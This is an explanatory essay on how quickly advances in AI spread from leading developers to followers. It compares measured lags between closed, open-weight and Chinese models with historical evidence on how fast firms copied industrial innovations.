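# How fast advances in AI methods spread, compared with other technologies

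## What spreads between AI developers, and how the delay is measured

Diffusion is the spread of methods, models or know-how from the developer that had them first to others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the developers that matter most are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. When one of these companies finds a better way to build a model, others tend to reach the same capability some months later. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, the o1 series, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several laboratories followed within months, and some of them used several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that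 collects data on AI progress.)

The developer or country at the frontier is the leader, and one that reaches the same capability later is a follower. A government that restricts chip exports, or a company that keeps its methods secret, accepts drawbacks to gain months of lead. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly followers catch up.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn one piece of text into another. Developers set these numbers through training. In the early stages, they have the model imitate text from the internet and adjust the weights after each error. In later stages, they rely on reinforcement learning, in which they set a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and the model tries many ways to reach it. American firms now use more than half of their computing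 resources for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Developing an AI model takes methods, compute, data and skilled staff. Methods are the design of the network and the training procedure. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data now includes specially built practice tasks as well as text. Much of the value of skilled staff is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and that documents do not fully convey. For example, an engineer who has watched many large training runs go wrong may spot the next failure early but be unable to write down a rule for it.

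Compute, unlike the rest, does not diffuse in the sense used here. Two developers can use the same idea at the same time, but a chip that one is using is unavailable to the other, so a follower has to buy, rent or smuggle its own chips.

### What can pass to a follower

The least that can spread from one developer to another is the knowledge that something is possible. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who believes that DeepSeek would be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been looking at nuclear fusion and air taxis, and ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. DeepSeek got evidence that this line of research could work, but not a method for doing it.

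An idea may spread through a paper, a blog post or a conversation, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes San Francisco house parties among the routes. The receiver then has to turn the idea into working code and find the settings that make it run at scale. This can happen quickly even when the leader discloses little. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A follower who can get the code can skip part of this work.

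Getting a model's trained weights, the parameters set during training, removes nearly all of the delay in matching that model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief can copy those of a closed one. But the weights do not reveal how the developer chose the data or which attempts failed, so a follower may have a capable model and still be unable to build the next one.

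A follower can also train its own model on another model's outputs, which any paying customer receives. This is called distillation. Followers can also buy some of the data. ChinaTalk points out that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

How much a follower gains from any of this depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise, test and use outside knowledge. A blog post may save months of work for a laboratory with good engineers and spare chips but be of no use to one without them.

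### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing power. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then finds a method that reaches the same capability with a quarter as much, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It can use less compute, or it can use the full 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

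Suppose a follower can use only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It cannot match even the leader's first model with the old method, but the new method lets it do so without more chips. Getting the method therefore helps this follower as much as quadrupling its computing budget would.

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. The real rate is very uncertain. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of two to fifty. In one of its comparisons, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better on a standard multiple-choice test than GPT-3, from 2020, although the two used about the same amount of training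 compute. That one comparison implies a rate of two to five times a year.

"Algorithmic" may be the wrong word for much of this gain, because the same essay attributes most of it to better data, including text written by other models. Followers can sometimes buy data, or generate it from a rival's model, without learning anything about the rival's algorithms. The essay also notes that some methods save more at large scale than at small scale. Such methods are less useful to a follower with few chips.

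### Copying, independent invention and adoption

People use "diffusion" for three processes. In the sense defined above, a follower learns something from the leader, whether by reading a paper, hiring an engineer or training on the leader's outputs.

A follower may also arrive at the same result independently. Developers read the same public research and use similar chips, so two of them can have the same idea a few months apart without contact. From outside, this looks the same as copying, because a second model appears some time after the first with similar scores. Secrecy can slow a copier, but it does little to slow a developer working independently. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how far behind the follower would be if it could learn nothing from the leader, which no benchmark measures directly. ChinaTalk estimates that the delay for Chinese developers would roughly double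 under that condition.

Adoption is the spread of a technology's use among people and firms. Counterpoint Research's *Measuring China’s AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (2026) uses "diffusion" in this sense, to mean the path from access to AI through deployment to economic advantage. A country can be quick to adopt AI but slow to build it, or vice versa, so a claim that China "leads in diffusion" may not be evidence either way about whether Chinese companies can train a frontier model.

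### Gap, lag and catch-up time

There are two natural ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The capability gap is the number of points between them on a capability scale on a given date. The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it.

Measuring the delay between developers requires a scale for comparing their models. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its zero point and units are arbitrary. Globaia, which republishes the data, notes that Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

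*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a model's lag from release dates, as the time between the first proprietary model to score at least as high and the model itself. It uses a different index, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, and the best closed model had already reached 60. The lag therefore measures how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model reached the same score, but it does not measure how far closed models have advanced since reaching it.

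If the frontier moves at a steady speed, one measure converts into the other:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ frontier speed in points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 index points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. A gap of 5 points is a lag of 4 months at the faster speed and about 7.5 months at the slower one. A later Epoch AI analysis, which puts the dividing point at the first reasoning models, finds 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024 and 6 for models without reasoning.

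| Frontier speed (points a year) | Lag for a 5-point gap | Lag for an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 14 | 4.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 15 | 4 months | 6.4 months |

If the leader speeds up, the lag can fall by half even though the follower is no closer in capability. And if the lag stays at four months while the frontier accelerates from 8 to 15 points a year, the capability gap grows from 2.7 points to 5.

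The formula does reasonably well on a real case. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release on 16 July 2026, when the best model available, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 162.5. At 14 points a year, that gap of about 5 points implies a lag of 4.4 months. The frontier first passed 157.3 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release. The match is this close partly by luck, because Kimi K3's score is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7, which the frontier passed about seven months before the release, to 159.7, which it passed about three months before.

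The measured lag also depends on what counts as a "match". For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which the table converts to between six and seven months, so the stricter definition fits the formula better. The lag also varies with the capabilities tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

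A third quantity, catch-up time, is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Policy discussions often confuse it with the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. This assumes that a lead of a given number of months allows a pause of the same length, which is true only if the follower keeps its speed when the leader stops. A follower 5 points behind that continues at 15 points a year catches up in 4 months, but one that manages only 6 points a year without a leader to learn from needs 10 months. If the leader slows without stopping, the catch-up time is the gap divided by the difference between the two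 speeds, and if the speeds are equal, the follower never catches up.

Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare a developer following the leader to a water-skier, who can at moments go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The comparison implies that the follower's speed comes partly from the leader. It fits overtaking better than catching up, because when the leader stops, the models and papers a follower could learn from to reach the leader's current level may already be in circulation.

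### The claim that AI is structurally diffusive

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes two views of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the tasks humans can. On the first view, it is "transformative but ultimately diffusive" because rivals invest, imitate and shift resources until early advantages disappear, and only the speed of convergence is uncertain. On the second, a leader could make its lead permanent. Sytsma endorses neither view and builds an economic model in which either outcome is possible.

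A technology is structurally diffusive if its own features make leads shrink unless the leader keeps renewing them. The idea that AI development is structurally diffusive combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own: lags are short today, leads erode unless renewed, and both would remain true under secrecy and automated AI research.

Lags between AI developers appear short today, but there is some reason to think the measures used make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Leading developers also hold back some of their best models for months, and comparisons of release dates leave those models out.

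Short lags do not prove that leads erode unless renewed, which is a causal claim about what would happen if the leader stopped advancing. A follower that has stayed four months behind for three years has advanced at the same speed as the leader, so the lead has not eroded. When the leader keeps advancing, there is little direct evidence on whether its lead would otherwise have vanished.

The hardest part to judge is whether all this would continue under secrecy and automated research, because today's lags arose while companies published papers, sold access to their models and lost staff to one another. If those conditions explain the short lags, then diffusion depends on choices that companies can reverse, and the word "structurally" is wrong. Automated research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, could also lengthen the lags, because a better model would speed up its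 owner's research. Suppose that a leader 5 points ahead doubles its speed from 15 to 30 points a year while the follower stays at 15. After twelve months the gap is 20 points, and the follower still reaches every level the leader once held, but eight months later instead of four.

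## How far rivals, open models and Chinese developers trail the frontier

Estimates of the lag for 2025 and 2026 range from a few weeks to about ten months. Part of this spread is real, because well-funded American companies tend to be closer to the frontier than Chinese start-ups. But much of it comes from which tests are used and what counts as catching up. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the tests its developer chose imply a lag of two months, while an American government evaluation found a lag of eight.

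### Leading companies against each other

First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes hands often. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give this sequence since April 2025:

| Company in first place | Model and score | From | Length of spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (147.3) | 16 April 2025 | 84 days |
| xAI | Grok 4 (147.4) | 9 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 103 days |
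| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), then GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) | 11 December 2025 | 70 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | 19 February 2026 | 14 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), then GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 5 March 2026 | 84 days by 28 May, still in first place |

The six completed spells in the lead have a median length of about seven weeks. Some changes of lead are too small to trust. Grok 4 was 0.2 points ahead of o3, but the uncertainty interval for Grok 4's score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in, which can undo a change of lead. The data behind its comparison of American and Chinese models ends in December 2025 and puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, so on those figures Google kept first place that month.

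A seven-week spell at the top ends when one rival passes the leading model, and other rivals can be further behind. Anthropic first passed o3's score with Claude Opus 4.5, 7.3 months after o3's release. It took six months to pass GPT-5 and 2.6 months to pass Gemini 3 Pro, and by July 2026 it had the highest-scoring model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored below a model that Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was only two months behind the frontier. A large American company can therefore be half a year behind and close most of the gap in about a year.

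### Open-weight models against closed ones

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 is four months. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers only five months.

The gap in points is even harder to compare across the two estimates, because the scale changed between them. The gap went from about 7 points to 8. But in October 2025 Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, and in the May 2026 table those two models are only 2.7 points apart.

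*How far behind are open models* measures the lag on 17 separate benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, instead of using a composite index. It sets a threshold at roughly every five percentage points of score and measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

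The lag in this analysis was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. That is a change from the earlier trend. On WeirdML, a private test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to replicate what GPT-4 could do, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

For cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the gap between open and closed models has instead narrowed since 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on both kinds of model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap,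 so the narrowing could be much smaller than a comparison of the headline figures would imply.

Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, was about 4.4 months behind the frontier on the Epoch index when it was released in July 2026, but it did worse at cyber tasks than this general score would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at these tasks. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) One of the tests uses 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 did better on the cyber tests than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

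A month of lag matters more when a skill is improving quickly. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If the improvement was steady, that lag amounts to about 36 percentage points, which is probably enough to determine whether a model is usable as an assistant.

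### A lag worked out from scores and dates

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6, between the frontier models GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

Kimi K2.6 lags by 153 days, or 5.0 months, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and by 256 days, or 8.4 months, counting from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A third method assumes that the frontier rose in a straight line between the two. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 is 46% of the way from GPT-5's 150.0 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5, which corresponds to 48 of the 103 days between the releases. On that assumption, the frontier passed 151.6 in late September, and the lag is 208 days, or 6.8 months.

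*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that models arrive in jumps, so an analyst has to measure the lag from the nearest frontier model above or the nearest one below, or fit smooth lines to both sides. All three are legitimate readings of the same data, but scaling01 prefers the smooth lines. Epoch AI's rule is close to the first method, which gives the shortest lag of the three.

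Uncertainty in the score also makes the lag uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. No model available on 20 April had reached the upper end, and GPT-5 had passed the lower end 8.4 months earlier, so taken literally the interval is consistent with any lag from zero to 8.4 months. The real uncertainty is smaller, because a change in the benchmark data tends to move several models' scores together. Epoch AI accounts for this by comparing models within each resample of the data.

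### Chinese developers against American ones

Every model at the top of the Epoch index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, though the lag varied over that period from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

The analysis ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed o3. The newer scores show that Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release. By then, OpenAI and Google had models that scored more than six points higher than o3.

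Epoch AI counts two models as equal in this comparison if their scores are within one point, so small revisions to the scores can change the measured lag. In the data to December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, 2.2 points below o3, so it had not caught up. In the May 2026 data, it scored 146.5, 0.8 points below o3, which the one-point rule would count as equal. The revision would shorten the measured lag by months, even though neither model had changed.

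The most careful test of a single Chinese model comes from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of the nine were non-public. It combined the scores with a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In the version CAISI used, the chance that a model solves a task is

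P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescaled the capability scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

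On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. According to CAISI, this is also roughly the usual distance between the American and Chinese frontiers. DeepSeek's own technical report has the model close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A selection of CAISI's results helps to explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
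|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics and science, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the two non-public tests and the cyber test. The cyber score deserves less weight because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. CAISI ruled out a faulty installation as the explanation for these gaps by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

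Several reports nevertheless describe the two countries as level. Scientific American, covering an earlier edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the American lead in model quality had disappeared, after a gap of nearly 20 percentage points on one test in 2023. The headline of Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) is similar. But models with nearly equal scores can still be many months apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro is three points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics benchmark in the table, where scores are so close to the maximum that the gap could hardly be much larger. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind, which is vague but fits the evidence better than parity does.

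### Do followers improve most where they are furthest behind?

A lag measures how far behind a developer is at one moment, or on average over many. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) ask whether, when a developer is far behind in a category, its next model improves more in that category. Their data come from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes determine each model's rating in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

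The main analysis covers 12 developers, eight categories and 106 occasions when a newer model replaced a developer's previous best. For each occasion and category, Raman and colleagues compare how much the new model improved on the old one with how far the old one was behind the best rival. They control for each developer's usual strength in the category and for the category's overall movement that quarter. Being ten points further behind is associated with 4.8 points more improvement (coefficient 0.48, standard error 0.117). The coefficient is positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

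This pattern could come from diffusion or from regression to the mean. One source of regression to the mean is noise in the ratings. If chance gives the old model too low a rating, both its distance from the rival and the next model's improvement look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this with the published error of each rating, and the coefficient barely changed, from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 individual votes at random into halves and calculated every rating once from each half. Comparing the two halves gave a false "catch-up" of 0.10, where their correction formula predicts 0.14. The votes cover only four months and three of the eight categories, but even the larger figure is less than a third of 0.48, so noise in the ratings can't explain most of the effect.

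There is a second form, which these corrections do not remove. A developer may release a model that really is weak at creative writing, by its own standards, and then return to form with the next one. No rival need have anything to do with it. Raman and colleagues ran a further regression that helps to separate the two explanations. If developers close 48% of their distance from the best rival, then

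new rating = 0.52 × old rating + 0.48 × rival's rating

apart from the allowances for developer, category and date. When the regression estimates the two numbers separately, it gives 0.36 for the old rating and −0.08 for the rival's, with a standard error of 0.12 on the latter. A stronger rival does not go with a stronger next model at all. What predicts a large improvement is that the developer's own last model was weak in that category.

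That pattern would appear if developers repair their weak spots or if their results simply fluctuate, so it is poor evidence that they learn from whoever is ahead. The method may also exaggerate the effect. The regression estimates each developer's usual level from the same releases it analyzes, and there are only about nine per developer. In a sample this short, a result below the developer's average tends to be followed by a higher one, even without any real catch-up.

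Raman and colleagues also find that model ratings have converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the 10th-ranked one fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this would happen without any developer getting closer to the leader, because a longer list of models puts more of them near the top. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, so companies releasing more versions can't be the only cause. It is less clear whether capabilities have converged too. Voters may no longer be able to tell which of two good answers is better, which would make ratings converge even if ability on hard tasks did not.

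### Why the estimates differ

| Comparison | Source | Tests | What counts as a match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed | Epoch AI | Epoch index | Follower ahead in at least 5% of resamples | 4 months (6 if its score must be higher) |
| Open and closed | *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | Crossing the same score threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
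| Open and closed | AISI | Cyber tasks | Similar performance | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Closed model scored at least as high | 3.4 months |
| China and United States | Epoch AI | Epoch index | Within one point | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and United States | CAISI | Nine benchmarks | Similar estimated capability | 8 months |

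The largest difference comes from whether developers could prepare for the tests. Public questions leak into training data, and a developer can adjust its model until it does well on a known benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers do more of this, which would make its four-month estimate of the lag too low. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The lag is four times as long on CAISI's tests as on DeepSeek's.

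Private tests put the gap at eight to ten months, which may be somewhat too high. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse. *How far behind are open models* also notes that OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that the ARC-AGI tasks pass through closed developers' systems during testing. Both could inflate the closed models' scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, and still found a gap of eight months.

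Saturated tests, on which most good models score near 100%, hide differences between models, so adding more of them to an average makes followers look closer to the leader. They distort the lag less when it is measured as the time between the leader and a follower reaching the same score, because the dates for lower scores can still be compared. However, they cannot show how far the leader has advanced past the top of the test.

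All of these estimates start from release dates, but the relevant date for diffusion is when a developer was first able to build the model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it 9.4 months after the release and 13.2 months after the announcement. The released o3 may have been better than the one OpenAI announced, so 13.2 months is an upper limit of a kind. Followers also take time to release their models, so release dates understate the lag only if leaders wait longer. Leading closed developers probably do, because they hold back some of their best models.

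Most of the estimates also choose the best follower in hindsight. Epoch AI uses whichever open or Chinese model has the highest score on each date, and the developer keeps changing. In early 2026 it was Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier at its release. Two weeks later Z.ai, another leading Chinese company, released GLM-5, which was 9.9 months behind. The best follower's lag is the right figure for predicting when any Chinese developer will match a new American model, but it is too short for predicting when a particular company will.

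Picking the highest score also favours lucky results. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than average to have had a lucky score, and the side with more models in the test has more chances of getting one. In *How far behind are open models* this is usually the closed side, so the measured lag is too long. Missing models also affect the measured lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no score in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, though it came out more than a month before the end of the period.

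The mix of skills an index tests affects how many months of lag a given gap in points represents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of progress. On three, which lean towards programming and mathematics, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. An index weighted towards mathematics and programming may therefore show a shorter lag than a company would see on work that is harder to mark automatically.

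Most of these biases make the short estimates too short. Four months is best read as the lag on familiar tests, with a generous definition of matching the frontier. On broad ability at unfamiliar tasks, the best open and Chinese models probably trail by closer to eight months, though that estimate could easily be off by two or three months in either direction.

### What a short lag does not reveal

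None of these figures shows how the follower caught up. Chan lists several probable reasons why Chinese developers have stayed close despite American restrictions on chips: more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation from American models. He doubts that distillation explains all of it, because Chinese laboratories also publish original work that American researchers recognise. Any of these routes could produce the same lag of seven or eight months.

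Comparing the models' training compute only slightly narrows the possible explanations for Kimi K2.5's score. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute, so Moonshot did not reach that level simply by using more compute. It may have found better methods itself, read about them, or trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

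The length of the lag also does not show whether a developer copied or worked independently. Anthropic, which has a large research staff and ample computing power, passed o3's score 7.3 months after o3's release, and Moonshot did so after 9.4 months. The two-month difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores, so it does not show which of them, if either, learned from OpenAI.

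## How quickly firms copied earlier industrial innovations

The best AI followers trail the leader by roughly four to eight months. Whether that is unusually fast depends on how long rivals in other industries took to copy each other, which economists began to measure systematically around 1980. Some of their studies measure how long rivals took to learn of an innovation. Others measure how long rivals took to produce their own equivalent, and only these are comparable with an AI lag.

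### When rivals found out

The economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues report in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987) that the median answer for new products was six to twelve months in nine of Mansfield's ten industries.

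When a product took more than 18 months to develop, rivals usually knew about it before it went on sale and could start work on their own version.

Studies of citations give longer intervals. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific research and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has read an idea, used it and published the result, so these figures overstate how long rivals took to learn of an idea. They are more useful for comparing science with technology, because both come from the same companies and the same method, and they show science spreading about one and a half times as fast.

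### The cost and time of making a copy

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981 on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Firms estimated how much it cost and how long it took to imitate each product legally. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

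Imitation time in this study runs from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product goes on sale. Both the time and the cost of imitation include building a prototype and a factory, and the cost also includes marketing. The ratio between the imitator's and innovator's costs varied a good deal between products, partly because drugs had to meet regulatory requirements and some innovations involved more research than others.

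The 70% figure compares how long two projects lasted, so it is not a lag. To get a lag, one also has to know when the imitator began. If the innovator needs T months from start to launch, and the imitator starts s months after the innovator did, then

lag = s + 0.7T − T = s − 0.3T

Suppose that an innovator's project takes three years and that a rival needs 25 months to copy the product, whenever it starts. If the rival hears of the decision to develop the product after 12 to 18 months and starts at once, it will launch one to seven months after the innovator. If it waits for the product to go on sale, it will launch 25 months after the innovator, or 37 months if it first needs another year to find out how the product works.

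DeepSeek's R1 reached some of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after its release. If DeepSeek started from nothing on the release date and took 70% as long as OpenAI, as Mansfield's firms did, then OpenAI's project took only about six months. If OpenAI's project took longer, DeepSeek either had already begun relevant work or imitated much faster than Mansfield's firms. A short lag may therefore be due as much to an early start as to fast copying.

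Patents made less difference to imitation than one might expect. They raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 patented products in Mansfield's sample, and at least doubled it for six. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Drugs were the main exception. Levin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because it is much easier to show that two molecules are identical than to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. A method for training an AI model seems more like a machine part than a molecule, and a rival can use it without showing anyone its code.

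### How long research managers expected duplication to take

The broadest evidence on how long firms take to produce a copy comes from a survey by Levin and colleagues, which 650 research managers in 130 lines of business answered. They estimated how long a firm in their industry would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough "to have a significant impact on the market." The table shows how many industries had a median answer in each range. The last column estimates the overall median, assuming that industries are spread evenly within each range.

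| New product | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible | Estimated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 57 | 33 months |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 15 | 23 months |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 13 | 19 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 5 | 10 months |

On these estimates, a patent delays copying by nine or ten months. The unpatented rows are the better comparison for AI because developers mostly keep their methods secret. A better way to train a model could be seen as a new production process rather than a new product, but the same calculation for unpatented processes gives similar results, with 24 months for major innovations and 11 for typical ones.

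The survey's cost figures are consistent with Mansfield's. The most common answer was that duplicating a major unpatented product would cost between 51% and 75% of what the innovator had spent on research and development. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also finds that patents tend to make duplication slower and more expensive, and that more expensive imitation tends to take longer.

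These are managers' opinions, and the managers may have been thinking of different innovations. Answers also varied widely within industries. The sample left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it probably underrepresents small start-ups. I would not put much weight on the difference between 10 months and 12, but the difference between typical and major innovations is large and appears for both products and processes.

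The managers usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten a typical one. This makes the survey more comparable with AI, where the lag is also measured for a few strong followers. The managers rated independent research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, with an average of 5.0 out of 7 for products. So "duplication" in the survey includes a lot of the duplicating firm's own work, and the survey does not separate copying from independent invention any better than AI benchmarks do.

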